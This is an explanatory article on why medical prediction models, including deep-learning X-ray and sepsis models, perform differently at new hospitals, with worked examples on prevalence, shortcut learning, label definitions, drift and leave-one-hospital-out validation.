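*Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, a 2026 review, includes a model that looks for this tear in the body's main artery on electrocardiograms. Its sensitivity was 75.8%, its specificity 83.0% and its PPV 3.2%. Those three figures imply that about 0.74% of the people tested had a dissection. At other prevalences, the same sensitivity and specificity give:

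| Prevalence | PPV | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 53% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 19% | 4 |
| 0.74% | 3.2% | 30 |

A team that recruited equal numbers of people with and without a dissection could honestly report a PPV of 82%. Resampling those patients would reproduce the figure because it would also reproduce the 50% prevalence.

A change in prevalence also makes predicted risks wrong. If nothing else differs, the developers can correct them by multiplying each patient's odds by the new prevalence odds and dividing by the old ones. A predicted risk of 80% in the balanced study is odds of 4 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.74%, the odds become 4 × 0.0074 = 0.03, or a risk of about 3%. The developers can make this adjustment only if they know the prevalence where doctors will use the model, which they can't learn from their own patients.

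Higher prevalence can also make a model look better at a hospital where it performs worse. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a health care network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A model trained on the NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 at the NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. With the threshold set for 95% sensitivity, its positive predictive value (PPV) was 1.5% at the NIH and 40.1% at Mount Sinai, although its specificity was slightly lower at Mount Sinai.

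### Scanners and hospitals as shortcuts

When Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals together, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. In Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

The network's AUC of 0.931 comes mostly from identifying the hospital where the X-ray was taken. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, partly from the metal markers that technicians place on the patient to show left and right. But most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital even without a marker.

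To test whether the networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues built training cohorts of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept overall prevalence at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column below shows the AUC that the hospital's name alone would give, calculated from the prevalences.

| Prevalence, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | AUC, new patients from both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
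|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network performed better internally and tended to perform worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by almost 0.1 either way, but the AUC was significantly lower there than internally for all four unbalanced cohorts.

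The link between hospital and disease also held in the test patients, so this was not overfitting in the earlier sense. It was not leakage between patients either, because Zech and colleagues kept each patient on one side of the split. A perfect correction would have left the 0.931 unchanged, because that is how well the network does on a mixture of patients from those two hospitals.

The risk remains even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones.

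### Different definitions of the disease

The outcome that a model predicts is itself the result of somebody's rule, and another hospital may apply a different one. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.90, and at a second hospital 10% of the patients recorded as diseased are really healthy and 10% of those recorded as healthy are really diseased. If the errors are random:

- In 81% of pairs both labels are right, and the model ranks 90% of them correctly.
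- In 18% one label is wrong, so both patients really belong to the same group and the model ranks half of these pairs as recorded.
- In 1% both are wrong, and the model agrees with the labels only 10% of the time.

The measured AUC is 0.729 + 0.09 + 0.001 = 0.82. The model hasn't changed, and it ranks patients by their real condition as well as before.

Sepsis models often have problems that reusing the same patients cannot reveal. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Lichtner (2026) tested a model built from American intensive care records on 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Its AUC was 0.84 on the American test set and 0.67 in Berlin. The usual definition of sepsis requires a suspected infection, shown by antibiotics together with laboratory cultures. The Berlin records had no cultures, so the study counted patients as having a suspected infection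 after at least three days of antibiotics.

The new label probably isn't the whole explanation. The model also used information on which measurements were missing, and that may reflect local test-ordering habits. The Berlin AUC also depended on how the model was scored, falling to 0.61 when it made a single prediction six hours before onset instead of one every hour.

*New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports a similar contrast for a Dutch model intended for general practice. Two versions had C-statistics of 0.80 and 0.84 in a hospital dataset that used an older definition of severe sepsis, and the C-statistic was 0.70 in another hospital's dataset that used the current one. The patients differed too, so the definition may account for only part of the gap. Labels also differed between sites in the study by Zech and colleagues, whose software counted a Mount Sinai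 X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites.

### Changes over time

A model can become outdated even in the hospital that built it. Collins and colleagues give the example of surgery, where better techniques mean that more patients survive, so a model built on older records will predict too many deaths. If improved care halves every patient's odds of dying, a predicted risk of 10% should be 5.3%. The ranking of the patients, and so the AUC, may not change.

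Measured drops in performance over time are hard to interpret because several things change at once. For example, the later patients in Coley and colleagues' suicide study also had different insurance coverage from the earlier ones.

Developers can't solve this by holding out the most recent patients, because they would then be fitting the model to out-of-date care. If they held out the earliest patients instead, they would be testing it on patients from the past. Collins and colleagues suggest using data from all the years to estimate the effects of the predictors and only the latest period to set the overall level of risk. They also recommend checking the model regularly once it is in use.

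### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Developers with data from several hospitals can use internal-external cross-validation to learn something about how their model might perform at other sites before testing it on outside data. This works like ordinary cross-validation, except that each fold is a whole hospital. The developers report each hospital's score, the average and the spread, and still build the final model from all the patients.

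Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation puts patients from every hospital in both the training and test folds, so a shortcut that works at those hospitals works in the test folds too. Testing on a hospital left out of training removes that advantage. In Zech and colleagues' study, the network trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the one trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.717 at the NIH. A developer with only those two datasets could have seen that the internal AUC of 0.931 was not a reliable guide to performance at a third hospital. The AUC in Indiana was 0.815, so the two-site results correctly warned of a drop but overstated its size.

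The spread of a model's performance across hospitals matters as much as the average. Two models might both average an AUC of 0.80 across ten hospitals, one ranging from 0.78 to 0.82 and the other from 0.65 to 0.92. An eleventh hospital could adopt the first model with some confidence, but would have to test the second on its own patients before using it.

Collins and colleagues describe a reassuring example, the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts whether adults with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Its developers had data on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. When they left out one region at a time, the C-statistic was between 0.75 and 0.77 in all nine. By contrast, the Parkinson's review describes a handwriting model whose balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% when the researchers left out one language at a time. Guessing would give 50% for a two-way diagnosis.

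Baygin and colleagues warn that the method's estimate is very uncertain when there are only a few sites. Each temporary model also trains on a narrower range of patients than the final model does. The method covers only the kinds of differences found among the participating hospitals. Results from nine British regions in one pandemic are weak evidence of how a model would perform in another country, and the hospitals that share data may be better equipped than those that don't.

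### Telling optimism from a change of population

When a model does worse at a new hospital, it is tempting to conclude that the internal estimate was inflated. It may have been, but the drop has three parts:

- **Remaining optimism:** any inflation still left in the internal estimate.
- **Difficulty:** the model's true AUC in its original population minus the AUC of a model built specifically for the new hospital.
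- **Transfer loss:** the new hospital's own model minus the original model, both scored at the new hospital.

The three add up to the whole drop, and only the first is an error in the internal estimate. Developers can measure that error by scoring the finished model on new patients from the original hospital, recruited in the same way soon after the study. If the score matches the corrected one, the internal estimate was accurate, even if the model performs worse elsewhere.

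To separate the other two parts, someone has to build a model at the new site. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend reporting such a model when the two groups of patients aren't clearly comparable, though its score needs correcting for optimism as well. AuntMinnie's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* reports an experiment of this kind. Researchers trained the same type of network to spot abnormal chest X-rays at the NIH and at Rhode Island Hospital, then tested each network at both:

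| Trained at | AUC at the NIH | AUC at Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| Rhode Island | 0.855 | 0.960 |

The Rhode Island network's score fell by 0.105 when it was tested on NIH images. If we assume that each network's score at its own site is free of optimism, 0.060 of that drop comes from the NIH images being harder, because even the NIH's own network scored only 0.900 on them, and the other 0.045 is transfer loss. The NIH network scored higher in Rhode Island than at home, but still 0.036 below the local network. Part of the apparent difference in difficulty may come from noisier labels or a different number of training images.

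Doctors can serve as the benchmark if there are too few patients to train a new model. In *An interpretable ultrasound-based deep learning system for early breast cancer*, the AUC of a combined model fell from 0.953 on the internal test set to between 0.803 and 0.809 on the external datasets, while the average AUC of five radiologists fell further, from 0.919 to 0.751 and 0.670. The radiologists weren't fitted to the original hospital's patients in the way the model was, so harder cases or poorer images are a likelier cause of the model's drop than a badly inflated internal score.

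Retraining on local data gives a rougher indication of transfer loss. The aortic dissection review describes a model whose AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at another hospital and recovered to 0.74 after the researchers adjusted it with that hospital's data. At least 0.07 of the drop was therefore transfer loss. The remaining 0.12 could come from harder patients, too little local data for a full adjustment, or an internal AUC that was too high.

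A drop in AUC on external data may also be due to chance. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients, a measured AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about ±0.05, which is larger than the average drop of 0.037 in the intensive care studies. Yu and colleagues note that external datasets are typically smaller than development datasets.

A model can keep its score at a new hospital even if its internal estimate was inflated. Suppose selection bias raised an internal AUC from 0.80 to 0.85, and the new hospital's patients are easier to classify, so the model reaches 0.85 there. The two figures match, and nobody would notice the inflation until the model was tested on new patients like the original ones.
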